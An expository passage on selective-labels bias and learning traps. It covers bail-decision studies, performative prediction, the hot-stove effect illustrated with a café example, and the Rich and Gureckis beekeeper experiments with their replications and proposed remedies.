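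Disagreement among decision-makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that a person whose outcome is missing under one decision-maker might have had a recorded outcome under another. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Which judge hears a case there depends mostly on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

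Their comparison starts with the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges released. These defendants' outcomes are known, so the researchers can work out what would have happened if an algorithm had jailed more of them. Stricter judges jailed an additional 13.0% of all defendants, which reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. Jailing the same number in order of predicted risk would have reduced failures to appear by 32.9%. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls its own method for such comparisons *contraction*.

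The comparison does not cover defendants whom even lenient judges jail. To estimate the effect of releasing some of them, Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records. If those filled-in outcomes are accurate, the algorithm could jail about 42% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) instead proposes adding data on the assumption that experts who consistently make the same decision are probably right. For pneumonia, this would resemble relabelling the asthmatic patients as deaths. Caruana and colleagues mention that repair but criticise it for confusing care with death.

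Selective labels do not always cause a large error. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded features. Releasing defendants in the order given by this model worked much better than the judges' actual decisions. Whatever the judges saw beyond the records therefore seems to have misled them more than it helped, which makes it less likely that hidden information explains the algorithm's advantage. The results held up qualitatively under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges might have known.

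The problem can reinforce itself when a model makes the decisions. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a lender or employer accepts a person only if the current model's score reaches a threshold, observes outcomes only for those accepted, and then retrains the model. If the model underrates a group of good borrowers and rejects them all, retraining data from accepted borrowers alone will contain no repayments from that group.

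### The hot-stove effect

People who learn from their own choices can also miss the evidence that would correct their mistakes. Denrell and March named this the *hot-stove effect* in 2001. After a bad experience with an option, a person avoids it and never finds out that the experience was unusual.

Suppose each cup of coffee at a café has a two in three chance of being worth 7 and a one in three chance of being worth 1, for an average of 5. A newcomer can make coffee worth 4 at home, and she returns to the café as long as her average there is at least 4. There is a one in three chance that her first cup is bad and she never returns. Over the long run, there is a one in two chance that bad cups at some point outnumber good ones and she stops going. She then wrongly believes that the café's coffee is worse than her own, and because she no longer drinks it, she gets no evidence that would correct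 her.

Now suppose the cup is good only one day in three, so that the average is 3. She will come back if the first cup is good, but bad cups will eventually outnumber good ones and she will stop coming. On average, this takes three cups. Coming back corrects her overestimates, so only her underestimates last, as with an agent whose behaviour people keep labelling.

### Friendly and dangerous bees

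In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) call a false belief that sustains itself in this way a *learning trap*. The café's coffee varies by chance, but they show that a similar trap can arise when every outcome is predictable.

In one experiment, 101 people played a beekeeper who met 16 kinds of bee. The bees differed in four features: legs, wings, antennae and body pattern. Only two features mattered, and only one combination of them, such as six legs with a striped body, marked a dangerous bee. Harvesting honey from a friendly bee earned 2 cents, harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10 cents, and avoiding a bee earned nothing.

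Suppose a participant gets stung and concludes that six legs are a bad sign. If she ignores body pattern, six-legged bees seem to be randomly dangerous half the time. Harvesting from them would lose 4 cents on average, so she avoids them all. Six-legged bees with spots are friendly and could correct her belief, but she no longer approaches any. In each round of 16 bees, she earns 16 cents instead of the 24 she could earn by using both features.

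One group learned the outcome only when they harvested, while another also learned what would have happened when they avoided a bee. After 64 bees, both groups took a test without feedback.

| | Outcomes shown for every bee | Outcomes shown only after harvesting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 81.5% | 71.5% |
| Agreement with the closest one-feature rule | 74% | 83% |
| Estimated share of dangerous bees (true share 25%) | 28.2% | 35.8% |
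| Named the right two features | 40.4% | 22.9% |

Someone who always follows the correct rule will agree with a one-feature rule 75% of the time, so the 83% suggests that people systematically used one feature rather than answering carelessly. The differences in the last two rows were only marginally significant. The groups also did not earn significantly different amounts of money, partly because a few people with full information harvested from nearly every bee.

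Because the groups differed only in the feedback they received after avoiding a bee, this experiment isolates the cause much better than hospital records can. But it concerns people, who may stop attending to a feature for reasons that do not apply to a fitted reward predictor. Rich and Gureckis therefore simulated the task with a model of human category learning. The simulated learner fell into the trap when it saw only the outcomes of its own choices. It avoided the trap when it either got the same amount of feedback about randomly selected bees or could not shift attention between features. So the trap in the simulation required both selective attention and feedback that depended on choice, and a shortage of data alone did not produce it.

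### Replications and remedies

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) found the effect again in a series of experiments. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) reports that fewer than 25% of participants who saw only the outcomes of their own choices learned the two-feature rule. A replication record for the 2018 study lists two successful replications. In one, the groups differed in their use of a one-feature rule by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original.

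Showing people the outcomes of options they avoid helps most of them, but that information is rarely available outside the laboratory. In simulations, making each bee more distinctive or occasionally hiding a feature reduced the trap after long training. In the 2018 experiments, people still fell into the trap despite various interventions that should have helped.

Li and colleagues had more success by reversing the payoffs, so that three quarters of the bees were worth −1 point and the rest were worth 3. Among people who saw only the outcomes of their own choices, the odds of using the two-feature rule instead of a one-feature rule were about eight times as high as with the original payoffs (confidence interval about 3 to 24). Li and colleagues suggest that frequent losses make people pay more attention. In a second experiment, the benefit remained when participants knew how common gains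 and losses were.

Another explanation is that reversing the payoffs changes which bees a mistaken learner approaches. Under the original payoffs, someone who relies only on legs avoids the bees that would show her she is wrong. Under the reversed payoffs, she approaches every six-legged bee because half of them earn 3 points, and she loses a point on each of the others. She now overestimates those other bees, so she can discover her mistake by approaching them. Comparing the two sets of payoffs does not distinguish this explanation from greater attention.

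Later studies examined the role of attention. *Examining the Relationship Between Selective Attention and the Formation of Learning Traps* linked more selective attention to the trap in 75 people. *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps* used eye tracking in two experiments with 324 participants. In the first experiment, many participants again relied on one feature and missed rewards. Liu (2025) notes that people in the trap often fail to notice when the rewards change.

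*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap, and learned its true structure better. Exploring can reduce rewards in such a task, so better learners do not necessarily earn more.
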